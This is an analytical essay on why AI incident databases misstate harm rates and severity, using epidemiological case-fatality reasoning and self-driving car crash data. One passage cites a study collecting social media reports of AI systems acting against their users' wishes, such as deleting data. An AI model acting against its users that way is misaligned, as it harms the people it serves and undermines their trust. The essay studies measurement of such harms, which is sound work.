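During an epidemic, an unresolved case is a patient who might still die. Some AI incidents are similarly unresolved, for instance when an injured person is still in hospital or investigators are still adding up the losses from a fraud. More often the harm is already clear when the incident enters the database, as with a fatal crash. This removes much of the delay that makes the crude CFR too low in a growing epidemic. Delay still lowers the recorded rate for recent months, and Abraham and colleagues found that it averaged 170 days for incidents involving autonomous vehicles.

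The open question is usually whether the AI system played a part. In the wrongful-death lawsuits over chatbots that Mengesha and colleagues mention, nobody disputes the deaths, but the courts must decide whether the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards, as the families allege. In epidemiological terms, the doubt is whether these are cases. Lipsitch and colleagues note that health authorities often grade cases as suspected, probable or confirmed, and that the CFR depends on which grades they count. A similar scheme for AI might treat an allegation as suspected and an admission or official finding as confirmed.

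The AI Incident Database includes all of these. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to attach a later lawsuit to the original incident, to state a regulator's or court's finding directly, and to keep describing the conduct as alleged if a case settles without an admission. If the evidence no longer supports AI involvement, editors may reclassify or remove the record. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes some uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of harm as unavoidable.

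Take an invented list of 100 incidents, 30 of them severe. Twenty of the severe incidents and ten of the minor ones are in dispute. The severity share depends on what an analyst does with these 30 disputed incidents:

| Treatment of disputed incidents | Severe | Minor | Total | Severity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include all | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |
| Exclude all | 10 | 60 | 70 | 14% |
| Include only the severe ones | 30 | 60 | 90 | 33% |
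| Include only the minor ones | 10 | 70 | 80 | 12.5% |

The last two rows show that the severity share of the genuine incidents on this list lies between 12.5 and 33 percent, whichever side is right in each dispute. These limits do not cover harms that never reached the list.

Excluding disputed incidents lowers the severity share in this example because most of them are severe. That pattern seems plausible where a death leads to years of litigation and a company quickly admits a small mistake. The opposite could happen where regulators investigate every death and nobody checks minor complaints. If 25 of the 30 severe incidents had official findings but only 35 of the 70 minor ones did, excluding the rest would raise the share from 30 to 42 percent. Lipsitch and colleagues give the general rule for epidemics that an analysis of resolved cases is biased if severity affects whether the outcome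 becomes known. Removing incidents always lowers the recorded rate, which falls by 30 percent in the table when the analyst excludes all the disputed incidents.

An analyst who includes the allegations may count some that are false. Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of recorded harms as a firm lower limit on the true number, which is right only if the recorded events happened and AI contributed to them. For most harm types, the missing incidents probably outnumber the false ones by a wide margin, so the limit is still useful. It is less reliable for a rare and heavily publicised harm, where a few mistaken claims could make up much of the count.

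Every patient eventually recovers or dies, but many lawsuits end in a settlement, which closes the case without anyone deciding what the AI system did. Waiting longer therefore doesn't always produce a finding, and an analyst who includes only incidents with findings would permanently leave out the settled ones.

A court may also be deciding a different question from the analyst's. Allmendinger and colleagues note that online platforms are largely shielded from liability for what other people post. Someone defrauded by a deepfake advertisement could therefore lose a case against the platform, but the incident would still belong in the count. It is probably best, then, to publish the figures with and without disputed incidents, and to judge AI involvement separately from legal responsibility.

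### Comparing one developer with another

People who can't find a harm rate may still hope to compare companies, on the assumption that any bias affects them all equally. This assumption fails if a company's fame also makes its harms more likely to be recorded. Suppose two firms each cause 1,000 harms, and 10 percent of the harms are severe in both. Journalists watch one firm closely and have barely heard of the other:

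| | Famous firm | Obscure firm |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harms | 100 | 100 |
| Minor harms | 900 | 900 |
| Severe harms recorded | 90% | 30% |
| Minor harms recorded | 20% | 1% |
| Recorded severe incidents | 90 | 30 |
| Recorded minor incidents | 180 | 9 |
| All recorded incidents | 270 | 39 |
| Severity share | 33% | 77% |

The famous firm and the obscure firm caused the same number of harms with the same mix of severity. Yet the famous firm looks seven times worse if we count reported incidents, and the obscure firm looks more than twice as bad if we compare the share of those incidents that are severe.

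Lipsitch and colleagues describe how this selection bias affects comparisons of CFRs between groups of patients. They imagine 2,000 people with Ebola, half of them in hospital. Of the hospital patients, 60 percent die, compared with 80 percent of the others. Patients are more likely to appear in the database if they go to hospital or if they die. With one set of inclusion probabilities, the death rates in the database are 65 percent for hospital patients and 97 percent for the others, which makes hospital look more beneficial than it is. With another set, the rates are 77 and 89 percent, which makes hospital look less beneficial than it is. Lipsitch and colleagues warn for similar reasons against ranking treatment centres by their CFRs.

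The size of the bias follows from the four inclusion probabilities. Lipsitch and colleagues combine them into a selection odds ratio. For the two firms, with F for famous and O for obscure, it is:

Selection odds ratio = (a1F × a0O) / (a0F × a1O) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.20 × 0.30) = 0.15

The odds ratio in the database is the true odds ratio multiplied by this number. Harms are equally likely to be severe at both firms, so the true odds ratio is 1. In the database, the famous firm's odds of a harm being severe are therefore 0.15 times the obscure firm's.

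This error arises when publicity raises the chance of recording minor harms by a larger factor than the chance of recording severe ones. There is reason to expect this, because if the database already has most severe harms, extra attention can add few of those but many minor ones. Well-known companies will then tend to have long lists of incidents that look comparatively mild. If the obscure firm's harms were instead all a third as likely to be recorded as the famous firm's, whatever their severity, it would have 30 severe incidents and 60 minor ones. Its severity share would be 33 percent, the same as the famous firm's. Both shares would be too high, but the comparison would be fair.

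Knowing how much people use each product only partly helps. If the famous firm's product has 100 million uses and the obscure firm's has 1 million, the true harm rates are 10 and 1,000 per million uses, so the obscure firm's product is 100 times as dangerous per use. The recorded rates are 2.7 and 39 per million, which correctly make the obscure firm's product look more dangerous, but only by a factor of about 14. If the two products were closer in safety, the safer one could easily have the higher recorded rate.

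Recorded incidents are heavily concentrated in a few companies. In May 2024, the AI Incident Database had 657 incidents. Agarwal and Nene found that the companies listed most often as deployers were Tesla with 39, Facebook with 36, Google with 28 and OpenAI with 20. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76 percent of them. OpenAI, which was outside that sample, had more incidents than any company in it except Alphabet. These companies have so many users that they would probably have many incidents under any reporting system. But Allmendinger and colleagues also warn that the databases overrepresent large English-speaking companies.

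The 76 percent applies only to the matched incidents. Malicious use makes up 8 percent of these but 43 percent of the full collection, largely because many reports of scams and fakes don't name the company whose system the culprit used. A developer whose tools are popular with anonymous scammers may therefore have few recorded incidents, while a carmaker is named in every report of a crash involving its cars. Atherton and McGregor add that a company's total in the AI Incident Database can reflect a broad range of products or the way editors tagged old records, and can change when editors merge two names for the same company.

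Openness can distort the comparison too. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a catalogue of failures by AI agents, notes that companies with mature disclosure programmes become more visible in its counts. If the obscure firm in the example began to publish half of its minor harms, its record would grow from 39 incidents to 480, and its severity share would drop from 77 to 6 percent. It would then have the longer list and the better severity share of the two firms, without any change in its product. Companies have little incentive to disclose more incidents. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched, the companies reported 33 in their filings.

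## Which harms reach the databases, and which are lost?

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass through to appear in an AI incident database, and it can be lost at any of them. Someone must notice the harm (detection) and realise that an AI system played a part (attribution). A record of the harm must exist and survive (recording), and it must reach someone who makes it public (disclosure). The database must then pick up the report (capture), and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

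The inclusion probability is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the harm passed the earlier ones. The numbers below are invented. Severe harms are 1.5 times as likely as minor ones to pass each of the first five stages, and all the harms are within scope:

| Stage | Minor harms that pass | Minor harms left, from 1,000 | Severe harms that pass | Severe harms left, from 1,000 |
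|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 500 | 75% | 750 |
| Attribution | 40% | 200 | 60% | 450 |
| Recording | 50% | 100 | 75% | 338 |
| Disclosure | 20% | 20 | 30% | 101 |
| Capture | 30% | 6 | 45% | 46 |
| Scope | 100% | 6 | 100% | 46 |

For minor harms, the inclusion probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent. The five stages together remove 99.4 percent of minor harms, though no single stage removes more than 80 percent of those that reach it. Severe harms are 1.5 times as likely to pass each stage, so their inclusion probability is 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 times as high, or 4.6 percent. A small advantage at each stage is enough to badly distort the severity share.

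Fixing one stage also has a limited effect. If disclosure of recorded minor harms rose from 20 to 100 percent, the database would still include only 3 percent of all minor harms.

### How harms drop out

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They suspect that unapproved use of AI at work or university is common but rarely reported because people conceal it. They also note that both databases define an incident as a single event, which leaves out harms that build up over years, such as a loss of critical thinking.

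In other cases the victim doesn't know that AI was involved. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No one affected can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist covers the story, and nobody has identified the pattern by the time the lender replaces the model. Such a harm would probably fail at almost every stage of reaching a database.

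Even when it is obvious that somebody used AI, the maker of the system may be unknown. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the maker is unknown in more than a third of the incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023. The database's editor, Daniel Atherton, told Booth that reports of a scam on Facebook will mention Meta but not the tool the scammers used.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* points out that some information would be missing even if the law required companies to report every incident, because a system's logs may not cover the failure, or somebody may destroy them.

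A case with no surviving evidence can reach a database if the people affected are vocal enough. In 2023, some students and staff at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reported seeing AI-generated nude images of female students in private group chats. The police recovered no images, but parents organised meetings and demanded action, and the story reached the local council, lawmakers and the British press. Richards, Benn and Zilka found in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that it became one of the most thoroughly documented incidents in the AI Incident Database.

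Richards and colleagues analysed the whole database as of March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media had reached it, almost all through English-language reports. Most contributors had submitted one report, but a handful had submitted hundreds each, and the most active were current or former editors. One prolific contributor said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time.

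The interests of a few people can affect what the database contains. For example, seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suggest that ShotSpotter may appear this often because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports.

Where a harm happens also affects whether it reaches the databases. Agarwal and Nene found that three countries accounted for 60 percent of the incidents in AIAAIC, and that the AI Incident Database's top sources were American or European newspapers. The 60 percent is weak evidence of bias on its own, because those countries may also use more AI. The reliance on Western newspapers is stronger evidence, because a harm covered only by a local paper in another language has little chance of reaching the database's editors.

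### Why companies stay silent

Companies often know more than any journalist about the failures of their own systems, but they have a legal reason not to write them down. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, explains this problem in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. McGregor had hoped that companies would contribute to a shared collection, but they largely have not. A person who sues over a harmful product must show that there was a harm, and in American courts they can demand relevant internal documents from the company, a process called discovery. The plaintiff's lawyers would look for an honest and detailed account of how the product hurt someone.

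The risk has grown. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome.

One reply is that companies already keep similar records under other names. McGregor calls user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws "incident analogues" because they serve some of the same functions. He recommends that a company's lawyers help turn lessons from incidents into engineering requirements without increasing its liability. He also argues that incident reporting is the best way for a company to support a claim that its products are getting safer.

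This is a good reply for making products safer, because an engineer can fix a fault without anyone calling it a harm. It helps much less with estimating a harm rate. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse reports that stay inside the company. A complaint log makes a harm more likely to be recorded, but no more likely to be disclosed. The log may also mix real injuries with complaints about slow software, and renaming a document doesn't necessarily protect it from legal discovery.

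US law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that the companies involved made before and after each one. For half of the incidents (950), neither filing mentioned that type of risk.

Filings covered the risk behind 67 percent of system failures, which include car crashes and false chatbot answers, but only 2 percent of what the study calls social system harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. The same pattern appeared within individual companies. Alphabet's filings, for example, had mentioned the relevant risk before the incident for 66 percent of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

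Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms that could cost them money. Someone injured in a crash can sue, whereas disinformation affects the public and rarely gives any one person a legal claim. The study can't measure how many harms are lost, because all 1,901 incidents had already reached a database, and mentioning a type of risk discloses much less than reporting an event. Still, it suggests that disclosure depends on who pays for a harm, not only on how severe it is.

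Lawsuits also publicize harms. Court complaints are usually public, so journalists can quote them, and families are more likely to sue over a death than over a small loss. Legal liability may therefore expose severe harms while discouraging companies from recording minor ones. Both effects would raise the share of severe harms in the databases.

### Is severity the main filter?

Case fatality logic assumes that severe cases are easier to detect, and there is good evidence of this for chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues say that a bad response to a suicidal user is unlikely to reach a database unless the conversation led to physical harm. Both incidents they found in the AI Incident Database for 2024 were suicides.

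Severity is only one of the features that make a harm likely to be included. Mengesha and colleagues also list harms that are sudden, new and clearly due to AI; victims who are vocal, well resourced and English-speaking; and fields that are regulated or fashionable. A mild event with several of these features can easily be included. Incident 462, for example, concerns an AI-generated sitcom that the streaming site Twitch temporarily banned for transphobic and homophobic dialogue.

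A severe harm without these features can go unrecorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* sorted 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor, by the harm to the individual child. Sexualisation was the most common type, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation with 131. Addiction or compulsive use had 79. According to the paper, this ranking doesn't show that sexualisation is more common than dependence on AI, which develops slowly and in private. Dependence can seriously harm a child even when it doesn't reach the news.

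Richards and colleagues note that the media favour surprising or controversial incidents. Lists of disease cases have no close counterpart to this preference, because a positive test counts even if it surprises nobody. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes two opposite effects on the AI Incident Database. Growing public interest in AI produces more reports, but as AI becomes routine, each incident may attract less coverage. The paper suggests that under-reporting heavily dominates, although this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

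This makes trends hard to interpret. Booth writes that reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. The fall might mean that there was less misinformation, or that it was no longer newsworthy.

Incidents involving a famous company are probably also more likely to be recorded. Richards and colleagues found that large technology firms had developed or deployed the system in 35 percent of incidents. Among incidents where the same organisation had developed and deployed the system, the figure was 68 percent. Some of this probably reflects how many users these firms have rather than their fame.

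How much these other filters matter depends on the figure an analyst wants. If journalists miss nine tenths of the harms in some country, whatever their severity, the recorded rate there is ten times lower than it would otherwise be, but the severity share for that country doesn't change. Combining countries can cause a further error. Here is an invented example in which severe harms are twice as likely as minor ones to be recorded in both countries:

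| | Well-covered country | Poorly covered country | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harms | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Severe harms | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Chance of recording a severe harm | 20% | 2% | |
| Chance of recording a minor harm | 10% | 1% | |
| Recorded severe incidents | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Recorded minor incidents | 99 | 9 | 108 |
| True severity share | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Severity share in the database | 2% | 18% | 3.6% |

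The database makes harms look about twice as severe as they are within each country, but milder than they are when the two countries are combined, because most of the severe harms happened where few journalists were looking. An analyst who knew only that severe harms are easier to detect would have wrongly predicted that the combined data overstate severity.

The CFR formula still works here if a1 and a0 are averages over both countries, because the average is lower for severe harms. But severity no longer causes the bias. Epidemiologists can face the same problem when a disease is deadliest in places with little testing.

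None of these studies can rank the filters by importance, because they all start from harms that reached a database. Ranking the filters would mean comparing a database with a separate list of harms, such as the crash reports that American regulators require for self-driving cars.

### Duplicates and composite entries

The databases also count some incidents more than once. The OECD groups articles within a four-day window, so a death that returns to the news with a lawsuit, a trial and a settlement could be counted as four incidents. Such duplicates are probably more common for severe harms, which stay in the news longer. In the earlier example of a database with 5 severe incidents and 9.9 minor ones, counting each severe incident twice would raise the severity share from 34 to 50 percent.

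A longer time window merges more duplicate reports but risks joining separate events. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected social media posts about AI systems that seemed to act against their users' wishes. Its software grouped posts with similar content, then merged groups that were within 60 days of each other, similar enough in wording, and about the same product and type of action, such as deleting data. The researchers checked 14 viral incidents by hand. They acknowledge that the final count could still be too high or too low, since two users of the same product can easily lose their data in the same month.

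Cleaning the OECD's data greatly reduces its incident count. The OECD's monitor listed 9,218 incidents in mid-2026 and had grown by that September, when Allmendinger and colleagues downloaded its records. They removed reports in which they found no harm or no contribution from AI, and merged duplicates. If the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC already covered an event, they counted it under that source instead. This left 6,129 incidents from the OECD.

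Some entries, which Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, describe a pattern instead of an event. One such entry can hide many harms. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The AI Incident Database records the whole affair as one incident, and its editors describe a tension between this and treating each family as a separate incident. Sometimes the number of harms makes separate entries impossible. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026, or about 160,000 a day.

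Composite entries, which combine multiple harms, can also inflate a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbot self-harm cases and had a language model estimate how many harms each entry contained. The estimates totaled two harms for the two matching incidents for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for the twelve for 2025.

Almost all of that increase came from two composite entries. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas across several platforms. The first is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm, because many of those users may have received a good response. Three of the other matches were safety tests in which researchers provoked the bad responses themselves.

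### Are the counts a lower bound?

Mengesha and colleagues call the number of recorded harms a "hard lower bound" on the true number. False allegations can undermine this bound, and so can duplicates and misread composite entries. With these errors, the recorded count has two parts:

C = a × H + F

Here H is the number of harms that happened (E × h in the earlier notation), and F is the number of extra counts. C is a lower bound on H as long as F is no larger than (1 − a) × H, the number of harms the database missed.

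This condition is easy to meet for harms that mostly go unrecorded. If 1,000 minor harms happen and the database includes 0.6 percent of them, it has six real incidents. The count would exceed the true number only if the database also had more than 994 false or duplicate entries. The condition can easily fail for rare harms that the databases cover well, so the lower bound is least reliable for these. If ten people die and the database includes nine of the deaths, two duplicates are enough to bring the count to 11.

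In the chatbot search, even the top of the range, 110,025, is well below the 4 million bad responses that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2025 from other data. The lower bound probably held, but only because the true number was so large. The range depended on a language model's reading of two general reports, and nobody had observed 10,000 separate harms. The recorded harm count is also useless for tracking the trend, since it rose at least 5,000-fold from 2024 to 2025 while the estimate from other data rose 1.7-fold.

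Elsewhere in the paper, Mengesha and colleagues make a weaker claim, which the evidence supports much better. They say that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm, because so many harms go unreported.

A safer minimum would include only individual cases, with duplicates removed. For 2025 that leaves six cases in the AI Incident Database and three in the OECD monitor, some of which may be the same. Counting these cases still assumes that the allegations are true, and with an estimated 4 million bad responses, a minimum of six is almost useless for estimating the true number.

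## What do known denominators reveal in the case of self-driving cars?

American regulators require companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars, and Waymo, the largest operator, publishes how many miles its cars have driven. Researchers therefore have both the numerator and the denominator of a harm rate, and a list of harms that doesn't depend on the news. They can use these data to check how much an incident database misses, and how far uneven reporting distorts a rate whose denominator is known.

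### Crash reports and miles

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision that causes death, injury or any property damage. The companies must also report each year how many miles the cars drove themselves.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) introduced a national crash-reporting rule, the Standing General Order, in 2021. It covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving, and driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise. Companies have to report a crash even if they learn of it only from a news story or a lawsuit and haven't checked the facts. They can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to report.

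The reporting threshold changed on 16 June 2025, when NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect. Companies must still report any crash involving an automated driving system in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag goes off or a vehicle is towed. The old rule also covered other crashes, even those with trivial damage. The new one covers them only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or hit something. For example, if another driver bumps an automated car and causes less than $1,000 of damage, the company usually no longer has to report it, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Two companies also no longer need to report the same crash unless they have different information about it.

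The federal order doesn't require companies to report mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, wrote to NHTSA in April asking for standardised monthly figures by location (IIHS, 2026). NHTSA declined a month later. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the order is an early-warning system for defects and is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

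Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, lists Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix as 74,000 in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Waymo's total across all cities had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

### News reports against California's collision reports

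Abraham and colleagues tested the AI Incident Database against California's collision reports from January 2019 onwards. The database contained 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025, which had generated 565 reports. It had between zero and four incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions a month.

The correlation between the monthly series for collisions and news was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Allowing the news to lag two months behind the collisions raised the correlation only to 0.199. Neither figure was statistically significant.

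The team also sorted the months in each series into six phases, such as "Rapid Expansion" and "Endemic Mitigated", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance, was close to zero:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

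The two records diverged when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the California data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, Abraham and colleagues found a higher average level of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, although the difference was not significant.

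These results are good evidence that the database can't substitute for a collision record, but the low correlation exaggerates the problem. The database averages less than one incident a month, so chance alone would keep the correlation low. Suppose California had about ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the database recorded a random 6 percent of them. It would have 0.6 incidents a month, close to its real average, but the correlation would still be only about 0.35. The measured value of 0.123 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.1 to 0.33, so the database may not be much worse than a small random sample.

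The phase comparison has a similar weakness. The database had no incidents in 54 percent of the months, so those months fell in a phase called "No Evidenced Occurrence". California had no months in that phase, so the two series could agree at most 46 percent of the time. Agreement was still poor in the 39 months when the database had at least one incident. The phases matched in 13 of those months, compared with about eight expected by chance.

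The two series also cover different things, so they would not have matched even if every California collision had made the news. The 75 incidents include some from outside California and some involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, which needs human supervision. A few aren't crashes, such as an incident in which the Waze navigation app allegedly directed drivers towards wildfires. Editors' projects can also affect the counts. Besides the Kosovo reports, Atherton mentions a number of autonomous-vehicle incidents among the clusters in the summer 2026 batch.

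Abraham and colleagues also describe January 2019 to February 2025 as 85 months, but it is 74. The start date may be wrong, because their percentages fit 85 months (46 months without incidents is 54 percent of 85). Correcting the error probably wouldn't produce a strong correlation, but the exact values of 0.123 and 0.062 are uncertain until someone repeats the calculation.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can extract more information from the database than a statistical model can. They set aside the Tesla incidents and read the reports for signs of major changes in California. They identified three: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in June 2022 and Cruise's exit in October 2023. Their software had found shifts in the collision data within six months of Cruise's expansion and within two months of its exit.

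This was not a blind test, because the team already knew how the industry had developed and had analysed the collision data themselves. A fairer test would give the news reports to experts who had not seen the collision record and ask them to judge each month using only what was known at the time. The team also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the changes they identified are changes in how much the cars drove, which is the exposure term in the formula for recorded counts, not the harm rate.

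In the abstract of the later version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, Abraham and colleagues still report a kappa of 0.062, which they call near chance. They also say that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss". That conclusion is too strong for an exercise done with hindsight.

The team also calculated a rate per mile. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database had 39 incidents and companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate fell by an average of 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the four years. The p-value was 0.274, so a trend at least this large would appear about 27 percent of the time if the true rate were constant. The fall could be real, but these data are also compatible with no change or a small rise.

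The miles in this denominator were all driven in California, although not all of the incidents happened there. The mileage also appears to be incomplete, probably because California's mileage reports cover testing but not commercial service. The highest monthly total for all companies combined is 1.05 million miles, in August 2023, yet Waymo alone reported 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, an average of 1.5 million a month. Adding the missing miles would lower the rate for 2024 and make the fall steeper.

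### A national crash rate

Mengesha and colleagues avoided news reports and used NHTSA's crash data for the whole country. They counted 537 incidents involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly property damage. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second. Crashes nearly doubled, but miles more than tripled, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. (Dividing the rounded figures gives 5.5 for 2025.)

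Mengesha and colleagues estimated the mileage for calendar year 2024 by interpolating an industry association's totals. For 2025, they scaled up Waymo's cumulative mileage to include other companies. They estimated that Waymo's cars had driven about 170 million miles by the end of 2025, which agrees with the 170.7 million that Waymo later published.

Waymo's share of all automated miles is much less certain. The industry totals suggest 49 percent. The other estimate, 68 percent, is Waymo's share of crash reports, which equals its share of miles only if its cars crash as often as everyone else's. Mengesha and colleagues calculated a total from each share and averaged the two. Here is the effect of choosing one or the other, assuming that all companies had driven 113 million miles by the end of 2024:

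| Waymo's share of all miles | Total miles by end of 2025 | Miles in 2025 | Crashes per million miles in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 347 million | 234 million | 4.4 | −54% |
| Average of the two totals | 300 million | 187 million | 5.5 | −42% |
| 68% | 250 million | 137 million | 7.5 | −21% |

The rate falls in every row, and Waymo's mileage also indicates a decline. Its cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, so they must have driven about 120 million in 2025. Even if no other company's cars had driven that year, the rate would be 8.5 per million miles, still below the 9.4 for 2024.

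The count of crashes may be a bigger problem than the mileage. NHTSA's new threshold applied for the second half of 2025, so some minor crashes that would have counted in 2024 no longer did. If Waymo's share was 68 percent, the new rule would have had to remove about 270 reports to account for the whole fall. With the average of the two totals, the figure is about 740.

Duplicate reports could also affect the 2024 rate. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash, and Teoh and colleagues found that 42 percent of the records up to the end of 2024 were redundant. If the same share of the 537 incidents for 2024 were duplicates, the true number would be about 310, or 5.4 per million miles. That is almost the same as the 2025 rate, although the 2025 count probably includes some duplicates too, particularly from before the rule changed.

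Mengesha and colleagues gave 91 percent weight to the conclusion that use rose while harm per mile fell. Their calculation treated the crash counts as accurate to within a factor of about 1.1, a margin too small to allow for a change in the reporting rules. The fall in the recorded rate holds up despite errors in Waymo's share, but some of it may have occurred because a crash became less likely to be recorded, not because the cars became safer.

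### Comparing automated cars with human drivers

A crash rate for self-driving cars is most useful next to the rate for human drivers, whose mileage is also known. But a person who scrapes a bumper often tells nobody, whereas a company has to file a report. With h for the true crash rate and a for the inclusion probability, the comparison in the records is:

Recorded ratio = (h_car / h_human) × (a_car / a_human)

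Knowing the miles driven doesn't correct for differences in the share of crashes that get reported. If companies report every crash and human drivers report half of theirs, an automated car that is as safe as a human driver will appear to crash twice as often.

Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that Americans failed to report more than half of all crashes to the police in 2019, and about a third of those that injured someone. Detection therefore depends on severity in a field where the denominator is known. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 crashes, 300 of which cause injuries. The police would learn of roughly 500, including 200 with injuries. The recorded crash rate would be half the true rate, while the share of crashes with injuries would rise from 30 to 40 percent. If a fleet of automated cars had the same 1,000 crashes and reported them all, it would seem to crash twice as often as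 human drivers but less seriously.

To make a fair comparison, Teoh and colleagues read the federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on the answer. Their sample shrank at each step:

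| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Federal records | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation in use | 736 |
| Crashes a person might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes involving Waymo cars | 89 |
| Of these, crashes with no human driver in the car | 64 |

The removed incidents included collisions with small pieces of debris and one incident in which a human was driving. Only 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes were serious enough that a person might have reported them.

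Waymo's cars had 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Without the adjustment for severity, Waymo's rate would have been higher. Between 17 and 19 percent of crashes in this category were serious enough to count, so the 64 came from roughly 340 to 380 crashes. At about seven per million miles, that is over 70 percent more than the human rate.

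Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Waymo would have needed about 203 police-reportable crashes to match the human rate, more than three times the number the researchers found. The results for individual cities are less certain. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate by 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the smaller gap in San Francisco may reflect inconsistent reporting. If people there report fewer crashes to the police, human drivers will look safer than they are.

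Waymo's own peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It compares crashes from the federal data with police-reported human crashes on similar roads in the same places. Waymo says the study found 79 percent fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The IIHS study, still a preprint, found 81 percent fewer.

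Waymo's researchers have dealt with under-reporting in two ways, as Teoh and colleagues explain. First, they add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. If a third of injury crashes go unreported, the true human rate is 1.5 times the recorded one, so an advantage of 79 percent after this correction would be just under 70 percent without it. But the unreported human crashes may not resemble the minor crashes that companies report. Second, they compare only crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which people are more likely to report. This requires fewer assumptions but leaves far fewer crashes to analyse.

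Even the mileage data for human drivers has gaps. Crashes are more common at night, particularly at weekends, but Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that researchers have lacked figures for how much people drive at those times. The IIHS study could not adjust for when the driving took place. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, the comparison makes them look more dangerous than they are.

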